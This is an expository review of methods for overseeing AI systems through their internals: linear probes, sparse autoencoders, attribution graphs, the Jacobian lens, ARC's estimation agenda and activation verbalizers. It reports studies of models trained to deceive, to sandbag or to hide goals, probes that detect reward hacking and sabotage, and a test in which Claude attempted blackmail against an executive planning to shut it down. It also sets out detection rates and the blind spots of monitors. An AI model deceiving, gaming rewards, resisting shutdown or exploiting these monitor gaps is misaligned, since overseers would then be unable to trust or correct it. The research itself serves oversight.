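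No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore lets the overseer become more powerful along with the system it judges, ideally staying only slightly ahead. A method for building overseers has ascription universality if, for any computation, it produces an overseer that dominates that computation. In a practical version, the overseer may also use the computation as a hint. One of his examples is debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer before a human judge. The debaters could share weights and activations with the learner throughout its training.

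An overseer of this kind would solve informed oversight in the simple case where the learner always takes the action with the higher reward, because we would trust the overseer's estimate of each action over anything the learner believed. In Christiano's example, a learner proposes a computer design with a hidden back door. If something inside the learner gives good reason to think the back door will work, the overseer has that reason too and can lower the reward.

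This demands less than reverse engineering, but how much less depends on what the learner knows. Christiano goes through several cases in which the learner is a program that training has selected because it predicts well. If the program reasons step by step from a few axioms, an overseer with the training data can check that the axioms explain the data, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the same steps. If the program simulates a room with two people in it atom by atom, the overseer also has to work out facts about the people from facts about the atoms. To do this, it needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a guess at how the low-level quantities correspond to things we have words for.

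His hardest case is a program that fills in a large matrix by an optimization procedure and takes its stock market forecast from a single entry. The other entries are meant to estimate how likely various pairs of statements are to be true together, but nothing in the program indicates which row stands for which statement. An overseer could learn from past results to trust the forecast. Working out what the rest of the matrix means, and whether to believe it, is much harder. An overseer with 4,096 unlabelled coordinates per token faces much the same problem.

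Christiano hopes that finding a bridging hypothesis is not much harder than finding the program was in training. He argues that a correct hypothesis explains both why the program respects constraints we know hold in the world and why its forecasts succeed, so a careful reasoner should prefer it to treating the two as a coincidence. He calls this discussion "pretty speculative" and offers no proof.

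The theory also lacks a definition of a "reasonable" way to ascribe beliefs, which Christiano considers the biggest source of informality. One reader objected that we can't in general deduce what a system believes from what it does, because the same behaviour fits different beliefs combined with different kinds of irrationality. Christiano answered that he doesn't assume a single correct reading and asks the overseer to do well against all the reasonable ones, but this makes the missing definition more important.

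The guarantee also depends on who the observer is. An observer who knows no chemistry might trust an overseer that overlooks an obvious chemical hazard. Christiano thought such a guarantee would still be fairly reassuring, and he expected that a better definition wouldn't depend on an observer.

He also did not show that any actual overseer meets the standard. He thought none of the practical designs he listed was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. He focused on whether an idealised overseer, which always finds the best argument or advice, could be universal. Even if it could, a real overseer would have to find those arguments with limited effort, and he left open whether access to the learner's weights and activations would help enough.

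## How much can a simple classifier read from activations?

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations during a run to predict the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack or whether the model has just lied. Someone has to choose the question beforehand.

The simplest kind is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016 and which has the same abilities as the linear reader in the two-bit example. To build one for Qwen3-8B, a researcher collects a few thousand runs, some with the property and some without, and labels each one. For every run the researcher saves the residual stream at one layer, often near the middle of the network, and at one token, such as the last. This gives a vector h of 4,096 numbers. The probe consists of a weight for each coordinate, together forming a vector w, and one further number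 b. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the coordinates, and σ turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 becomes 50 per cent, 3 becomes about 95 per cent and −3 about 5 per cent. An optimiser then adjusts the probe's 4,097 numbers to reduce its average penalty on the labelled runs. This is the same penalty that defines usable information. The learner's weights stay fixed.

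Finally, the researcher picks a threshold above which the probe flags an example, usually set so that the probe flags a tolerable share of harmless examples, say 1 per cent.

A text has many tokens, so the researcher also has to decide how to combine their scores. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains an attack of ten tokens, and the score w·h + b is 5 on those ten and −1 on the rest. The mean is about −0.99, which would suggest the prompt is harmless, while the maximum is 5. But if the probe uses the maximum, a single odd token can make it flag a long harmless document.

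### Detecting reward hacking during generation

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used linear classifiers to detect reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions, one on examples of reward hacking, and four on mixtures containing 5 to 90 per cent hacks.

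At each of the last four layers, the monitor passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation vector as a list of numbers, most of them zero) and a compression step. A linear classifier then estimated the probability that the activations came from the version trained only on hacks. The monitor averaged these probabilities over tokens and layers and raised an alarm if the average reached 0.5.

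The classifiers were trained only on the two pure versions. The monitor's alarms were compared with GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers. On the versions trained with some hacks, the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that were right, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The signal was strongest early in the written reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen, so a monitor that stopped reading early would do worse on Qwen.

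This experiment labels each activation by the version of the model that produced it, not by whether the particular answer was a hack. This is a weakness, because the classifier may partly recognise the general style of a model that has been through that training. The comparison with GPT-4o is better evidence that the classifier detects hacks, but it can only show that the classifier agrees with a judge that reads text. The classifier's advantage is that it can raise an alarm before the answer is finished.

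### Detecting lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on pairs of runs in which a system prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive. They reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. When they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. Probes of this type also tend to flag fiction and role-play, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), so they may respond to something broader than deceit, such as the difference between factual and creative writing.

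Cooney and colleagues later tested lie detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie, and found that detection worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to lie without being instructed to. Some of these models assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender, and others deliberately do badly at maths questions in English.

On these models, the balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. A newer probe, which reads the activations at the learner's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript, including the written reasoning, scored 0.82. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 Pro because the dataset includes only examples in which the secret was visible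 in the reasoning.

Part of the drop came from the threshold, which had been set on ordinary conversations and was in the wrong place for these models. The scores still carried some information. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen lie had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen honest answer.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results with more data and larger probes. The training set has 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier. The probes read six layers, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the network. The researchers trained linear probes and three larger kinds, including a small transformer and a design called EFC, both of which combine information across layers and tokens.

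Researchers tested the probes on agents that use tools to carry out a task. In half the runs of one test, SHADE-Arena, they also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task. After each step they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers measured how suspicious the step was. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent, against 97.7 for the best text monitor. On a second test, BashArena, the best probe reached 98.0 and the best text monitor 97.6.

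The text monitors were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they received the agent's actions but not its written reasoning, and because providers' safety filters blocked some requests to the commercial monitors.

The gap was wider when each detector was set to flag 1 per cent of innocent steps. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 73 per cent of the steps after the sabotage began, while the model reading its own transcript caught 30 per cent. On Kimi K3, another large open model, the best probe caught 64.5 per cent and was narrowly beaten by a monitor using GPT-6.1 Sol, whose refusals counted as alarms. Larger probes weren't always better. The linear probes caught only 16 per cent on Kimi K3, but on Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra they caught 46 per cent, more than any of the larger probes.

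### Lies that leave no trace in the text

A text monitor is weakest when a model has a secret and always denies it. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having any hidden goal. A monitor that sees only the denial has no evidence of the hidden goal.

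Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the study by Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish false denials from true ones. Their AUROC was between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent on five of the models, 81 and 83 per cent on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 63 per cent on the one that underperforms at maths. These results look far better than the earlier ones, but the researchers kept only denials for which a monitor reading the written reasoning agreed with the label, and AUROC doesn't depend on choosing the right threshold.

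A simpler method did about as well as the probe. Each model was asked whether it had answered truthfully, and the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie were compared. The median AUROC was 91.3 per cent, against 90.8 for the probe. An overseer who can see a model's output probabilities may therefore get much of the probe's benefit without access to the activations.

One of the eight models steers enterprise customers who ask about computer hardware towards a fictional company, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. The paper suggests that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free users. An auditor who posed only as a free user would have learned almost nothing from the probe.

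### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also developed probes to stop people from using their models for cyberattacks or weapons. A text monitor could find this misuse too, since the evidence is in the text, but a probe needs less computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

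*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. It compared the probes with Gemini models that read the prompt and gave a verdict. Its preferred probe scores windows of ten tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others, and takes the highest score.

| Error | Linear probe, mean over tokens | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor |
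|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks newly disguised as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

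The plain linear probe missed nearly every attack in the long prompts, which could run to about a million tokens, because averaging diluted the signal. Taking the maximum of a moving average instead cut the miss rate to 1.73 per cent, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless long prompts from 0.5 to 13.55 per cent.

The preferred probe did better than the text monitor, Flash, on long prompts and on known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. It did much worse on newly disguised attacks and on attacks that develop over a conversation. The paper's overall measure of error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On that measure, the probe had an error of 2.64 per cent and Flash 2.04 per cent, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

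Combining the probe with Flash gave the lowest error. The probe classifies the clear cases, and only the doubtful ones, about 8 per cent of the total, go to Flash. The margins of error are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving from using Flash less often. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes now used in Gemini products.

Anthropic's probe is linear but reads all layers of Claude at once. It missed about 1.4 per cent of the attacks in a set of about 7,000 conversations in which testers had tried to get help with weapons. That nearly matched a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's scores with the text classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the scores of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues explain this by showing that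 a text classifier's scores agree less closely with the probe's than with another text classifier's.

### When bad actions are rare

Even a very accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and a probe flags 99 per cent of the bad actions and 1 per cent of the good ones. Among a million actions, it flags 99 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones, so only about 1 per cent of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

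A text monitor could then check only those 10,098 actions. If it has the same error rates as the probe and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, it flags 98 of the bad actions, missing one that the probe caught, and about 100 of the good ones. About half of the remaining alarms are then correct, and the expensive monitor has read only 1 per cent of the traffic.

This depends heavily on the probe and the monitor making unrelated mistakes. If they tend to wrongly flag the same good actions, so that the monitor confirms 20 per cent of the probe's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 2,000 false alarms will remain and fewer than 5 per cent of all the alarms left will be correct. The weaker agreement between Anthropic's probe and its text classifiers is therefore an advantage, in addition to the computation the probe saves.

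Anthropic tried combining a probe with a text classifier on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the combined score would have led to a refusal in 0.05 per cent of cases. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 1,736 hours of trying to break the system. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refusals would have been justified. If one request in 10,000 had been dangerous, at most one refusal in five could have been justified.

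False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because agents take many steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, an honest run of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic use.

### Where the labels come from

Each of these probes learned from labelled examples, so it extends a judgement that somebody could already make. Anthropic's probe used labels from a text classifier. For *hacktrace* (2026), a detector of reward hacking in code, GPT-5.4 labelled the examples, and a person audited the labels, using a language model to help read the code. A probe can make such judgements faster and cheaper, but it won't by itself reveal a fact that nobody suspected. Even an overseer with novels known to be copied would train a probe for plagiarism only if it had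 already considered the possibility of plagiarism.

A lie probe gets around this in part, because the same property can turn up in very different situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained mainly on falsehoods that a reader could check against the conversation, yet the probes also detected false denials that no reader could have checked. An overseer with no particular suspicion could ask the learner whether it did anything the user didn't ask for, and use the probe on the answer. On SHADE-Arena this general question worked almost as well for the largest models as asking about a hidden side task. In the longer runs of BashArena it produced more false alarms, so the authors used the specific question there. The method also fails if the learner doesn't believe that its answer is false, as may be the case with a habit it cannot report. (A model that can answer open questions about activations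 would need less guidance, but brings problems of its own.)

Deception is an especially hard property to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector properly. They compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One possible test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024 may have been deceiving its users or merely responding to a cue, and a probe that detects the cue might miss a planned deception.

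Many experiments get a model to lie by asking it to play a role, and it's unclear whether a model playing a liar is trying to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, such as labelling falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, or training models to deceive. They think these would help but not be enough, because researchers would still have to establish what the model believes.

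Cooney and colleagues tried to establish whether the models with a secret about gender believed the opposite of what they said, by giving them tasks where the secret would matter. One model used feminine forms for the speaker when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Across such tasks, the models based on the newer Qwen version acted on the secret 78 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence of a belief, but they point out that the approach is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies they can detect in some other way, and they don't know how well a probe would detect the others.

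## Would analysing the network's parts serve better than the raw record?

An overseer who doesn't know what to probe for might prefer a description of everything the activations contain. Researchers have therefore tried to break activation vectors into meaningful parts, name the parts, and report which ones are present. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to use single neurons as the parts.

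### More concepts than dimensions

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Imagine a network that has to store three concepts, French, poetry and computer code, in a vector of only two numbers. It can give each concept an arrow in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

French (1, 0), poetry (−0.5, 0.87), code (−0.5, −0.87).

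To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the vector by that concept's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. For a French news report, the vector is (1, 0), and the three checks give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the network treats anything below zero as absent, it correctly finds only French. For a French poem, the arrows for French and poetry add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network still finds the right two concepts, but the signal is weaker. If all three concepts occur together, their arrows cancel out and the network finds none of them.

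The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text. But an overseer who watches only the first coordinate can't tell an English poem from a computer program, because both give −0.5. With 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 1/64, so a network can fit in many more concepts than it has coordinates. Each coordinate then takes part in many concepts.

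### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Wilhelm and colleagues used as a first step in their monitor for reward hacking, try to recover the arrows from the activations alone. One part of the autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a long, mostly zero list z, and another part rebuilds the vector from the list. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, write the two steps as

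z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and f is usually a function that turns negative values into zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, and the rebuilt vector ĥ is the sum of these directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant. Training needs no labels. In a common version, it adjusts the matrices to make this loss as small as possible over a large number of activations:

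L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total feature strength. A larger λ gives shorter lists of features and worse reconstructions.

The full set of features is called a dictionary. Meng and colleagues used dictionaries of about 262,000 features per layer for Google's Gemma 3 models. A dictionary of that size for Qwen3-8B would have 64 features for each coordinate of the residual stream. Only a small fraction of the features are active at once. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and found fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

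The overseer would get a list such as "French, 0.8; verse, 0.6; rhyme at line end, 0.3" instead of 4,096 unlabelled numbers. If the list for a new novel included "text reproduced from memory", the overseer could notice it without already suspecting plagiarism. But 300 features for each of 1,000 tokens make 300,000 entries at a single layer, so the overseer would need a way to pick out the important ones.

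The loss also doesn't reward features for making sense to a person, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. In the example with three arrows, the autoencoder can rebuild the vector for a French poem from the French and poetry features, each at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds it equally well with a penalty of λ. If French poems are common enough, training may create that feature, and the list for such a poem may then include neither "French" nor "poetry".

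### Naming the features

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Researchers can test the label by checking how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text.

A label can do well on that test and still be wrong. Suppose that nearly all the copied passages in the text collection are in quotation marks. A feature that detects quotation marks might then get the label "copied text". The label would predict the feature's activity well in that collection, but not in a plagiarised novel, where the copied text isn't in quotation marks. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers who automated this kind of labelling in 2023 recognised that their test couldn't distinguish a label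 for what a neuron responds to from a label for something correlated with it, so a label that scores well may fail when the data change. Other studies that Meng and colleagues cite found labels that were too broad, or that missed how a feature affects the model's output.

Meng and colleagues tried to avoid the examples. They added a feature's direction to a language model's activations and trained the model to produce a description of the feature, using existing labels as the target answers. For features not used in training, they compared the model's descriptions with example-based labels that had passed a strict quality filter. The two agreed for 50.6 per cent of features a quarter of the way through the largest Gemma 3 model, but for only 24.5 per cent at a late layer with the same amount of training data. The new method may cause most of the disagreement, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge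 that even agreement wouldn't prove a label correct. Still, an overseer who got different labels from the two methods would have to find out which to believe.

Some of what the model represents has no feature to label. Templeton and colleagues reported that their reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent was missing. They also found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. An overseer can tell from the reconstruction error that something is missing, but not what it is.

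### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't show which of them led to the output. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace how features contribute to one another and to a single output token. Šekrst and Geld discuss a 2025 example from Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The researchers first trained a replacement model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the network's MLPs using sparse features. They recorded which features were active on the question and calculated how much each one added to later ones. They held the attention patterns from that run fixed, so the calculation took only multiplication and addition. As an invented example, if the Texas feature had a strength of 2 and each unit added 0.6 to the input of a feature that promotes "Austin", its contribution would be 1.2.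 The researchers kept the largest contributions, which formed a graph from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

At this point the graph was only a hypothesis. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas feature and put one related to California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin without using Texas, the swap should not have produced California's capital.

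Šekrst and Geld object that the graph describes the replacement model, which could produce the same outputs as the original by a different mechanism. They concede that the swap partly answers this, because "Sacramento" came from the original model. If the graph had misdescribed the original, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared. But the features the researchers manipulated still belonged to the replacement.

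The share of the computation that a graph leaves unexplained varies from prompt to prompt. Whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unlabelled error terms. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

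Each graph also explains only one token, and Šekrst and Geld note that even one prompt took a great deal of human effort. They consider the approach valid in theory but say it does not scale. If a person needed two hours per graph, a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. An overseer could still use the graphs for a few decisive tokens, such as the one where an agent chooses to delete a file, if something else had already identified those tokens.

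### Which internal states can be put into words?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) takes its dictionary of directions from the model's own vocabulary, so every direction comes with a name. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds the changes to a layer's activations that would make the model more likely to produce a given token, immediately or later in the text.

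A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final layer changes when someone slightly changes each number at an earlier layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, over positions t in each prompt, and over t and all later positions t′:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

To read an activation vector, Gurnee and colleagues multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a ranked list of tokens. They average the matrix over prompts because, on a single prompt, a change might favour a word only because of something peculiar to that prompt. An older method, the tuned lens, trains a similar matrix to match the model's eventual output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens is instead derived from the model's own local behaviour and isn't fitted to a decoding objective.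 Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to go straight to the answer, while the Jacobian lens shows the intermediate steps.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

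Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how a single swap of France for China changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Countries were the easiest case. The full test also covered months, animals and number words, and overall the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

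In the middle layers, only about 25 of these token directions were clearly active at a time, and they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can form. They compare it to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

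Researchers tested whether the model's reports depend on the J-space by asking it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had obtained a vector for each concept by a different method and split it into its J-space part, which held 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space parts of two concepts brought the swapped-in concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5 per cent of trials, and in none when the researchers also kept the relevant J-space values fixed.

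The model can use information that it can't report at the time. When it continued a passage with lines of a certain width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space changed that answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines. The count was available for both tasks, but it entered the J-space only when the model had to state it or reason with it.

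A habit of copying could work like the line breaks. If training had made it automatic, the learner might plagiarise without "copy" appearing in the lens, and might be unable to report the copying when asked. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility for misaligned behaviour in general, and do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough.

Their results also make the reconstruction figures for sparse autoencoders harder to interpret. If a few per cent of a vector's variance can determine what the model reports, a dictionary that misses a third of the variance could be missing what the overseer needs, or nothing important. They also found that only a small fraction of autoencoder features align with the J-space and that the others mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, so an overseer who received every active feature would have to read through many of those too.

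In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Without intervention, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71 per cent of runs, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, it wrote this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

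Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests a more boring explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Removing those directions may keep the model from writing words like "test", and their absence then changes the rest of its reasoning. He still expects some real effect.

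Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the lens. It can only identify concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. At some positions, the top words make no sense.

Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and his assessment fairly states the case for all these tools. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and he wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a given investigation, but he says basically no existing interpretability technique is free of these faults. He would use the lens to suggest explanations for a model's strange behaviour, and an investigator would then have to confirm them by other means. He thinks sparse autoencoders probably capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones. The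 lens takes far fewer resources to build, and he found that ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough.

That defence is reasonable for an auditor who has time to follow up suggestions, but weaker for an overseer that has to assign a reward to every action in training and can't investigate each one. Experiments can test whether auditors with these tools actually reach better judgements.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

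None of these methods covers inputs that nobody has run. ARC aims to cover them by estimating from a model's weights how often the model would behave catastrophically, given a description of the inputs it will receive.

A single neuron shows why this could work. Suppose its inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and it adds them up using weights whose squares sum to 1. The total then follows the same bell curve. If a total above 5 counts as a catastrophe, anyone who has read the weights can calculate that its probability is about 1 in 3.5 million. Someone who ran the neuron on a million random sets of inputs would have a 75 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe.

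An ARC researcher, writing only for himself, says the guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Training has shaped the weights to produce behaviour that looks good to the overseer, and possibly to fool it, so a good record may come from a deceptive model.

He illustrates the rule with a problem about prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, a sampler would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. An estimator of ARC's type assumes instead that the +1s and −1s balance out and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It therefore takes the unchecked numbers to average 0, and its estimate for the whole range is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

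Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its assumptions are wrong. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason for such a failure, some structure that a person could find and add to the estimator as advice. The whole approach depends on this conjecture.

So far, ARC has an algorithm for MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. It starts with the input distribution and calculates summary statistics for each layer in turn, such as averages and how the values vary together. On average over the random weights, it uses less computation than sampling to estimate the network's mean output to a given accuracy.

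This work is a long way from estimating how often a deployed language model will cause a catastrophe. A trained model's weights are full of structure, and the ARC researcher admits that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving such weights. ARC plans to record structure as training creates it, partly because a finished network could in principle be too obfuscated to analyse. It has also spent very little time on inputs that, like real conversations, don't follow a bell curve. The estimate would require a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the researcher calls the most neglected part of the agenda and doesn't expect to be able to test for years.

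Even with a reliable failure rate, an overseer could not tell whether the novel it was judging was copied. That would require what ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to tell when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. The researcher writes that he can't begin to explain how it would work and has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either.

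## Can a second model put activations into words?

In 2016 Christiano sketched a way to explain a learner's computation without choosing beforehand which property to look for. A third system, C, would read the computation of the learner, A, and write an explanation, z, for the overseer, B. B would receive z as an extra input when judging A's output, and training would reward C according to how informative z was to B. If A had copied a novel, the title of the original would be a very informative z. In the oracle model, a very informative z would be the 64-bit string that A used in the back door.

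Christiano doubted that C would find A's computation any easier to read than B does, because A's activations developed for A's own use, not for B or C to read. If C can't find the title of the copied novel in the activations, rewarding it for informative explanations gives it no information about where to look.

Researchers since then have usually started C as a copy of A. The copy has the same layers that use these activations in A, so it may have some ability to interpret them without training. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, rely on this ability alone. They insert an activation into the model's run on a new prompt and have the model describe it. But a copy may fail when it receives a vector from the middle of the network in place of a word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports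 that its untrained copies wrote nonsense. Most recent methods therefore train the copy as an activation verbalizer, a model that describes activations or answers questions about them in ordinary language.

### Training on questions with known answers

The obvious way to train a verbalizer requires activations paired with correct statements about them, which nobody has. In LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt got around this by putting known information in the learner's prompt. As Barez and colleagues describe the procedure, a commercial language model writes a control prompt that gives the learner an attribute, such as a goal or persona. It also writes a question about that attribute and the correct answer. The researchers run the learner with the control prompt and save its activations. They then train the verbalizer to produce the answer when given the activations and the question.

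In one example from this dataset, the learner has agreed to build a logical paradox out of quantum mechanics, and the user asks it for a thought-provoking idea. The verbalizer is asked how the assistant engages the user, and the target answer is that it presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. An overseer hopes that a verbalizer trained on thousands of planted attributes can also report one that nobody planted. Barez and colleagues list this kind of generalisation among the method's open difficulties.

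Earlier verbalizers had learned one narrow task, such as describing a model's beliefs about its user, and researchers had tested them on the same kind of task. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks and tested them on tasks very different from the training data. They call these models activation oracles. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an oracle is typically an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model being trained.

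Part of the training needs no planted answers. The oracle receives an activation from ordinary text and has to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came just before it. These exercises are easy to produce and give the oracle practice at getting information out of activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that this practice made oracles better at answering questions afterwards.

The overseer can ask an oracle about anything, such as whether the model knows it is being tested, but the answer depends partly on how the overseer asks. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and a single set of questions, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. On one test, oracles that had been trained heavily to reproduce text ignored the question and tried to reproduce text again. An oracle asked whether the model thinks its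 user is Russian might also say yes because the question suggests it.

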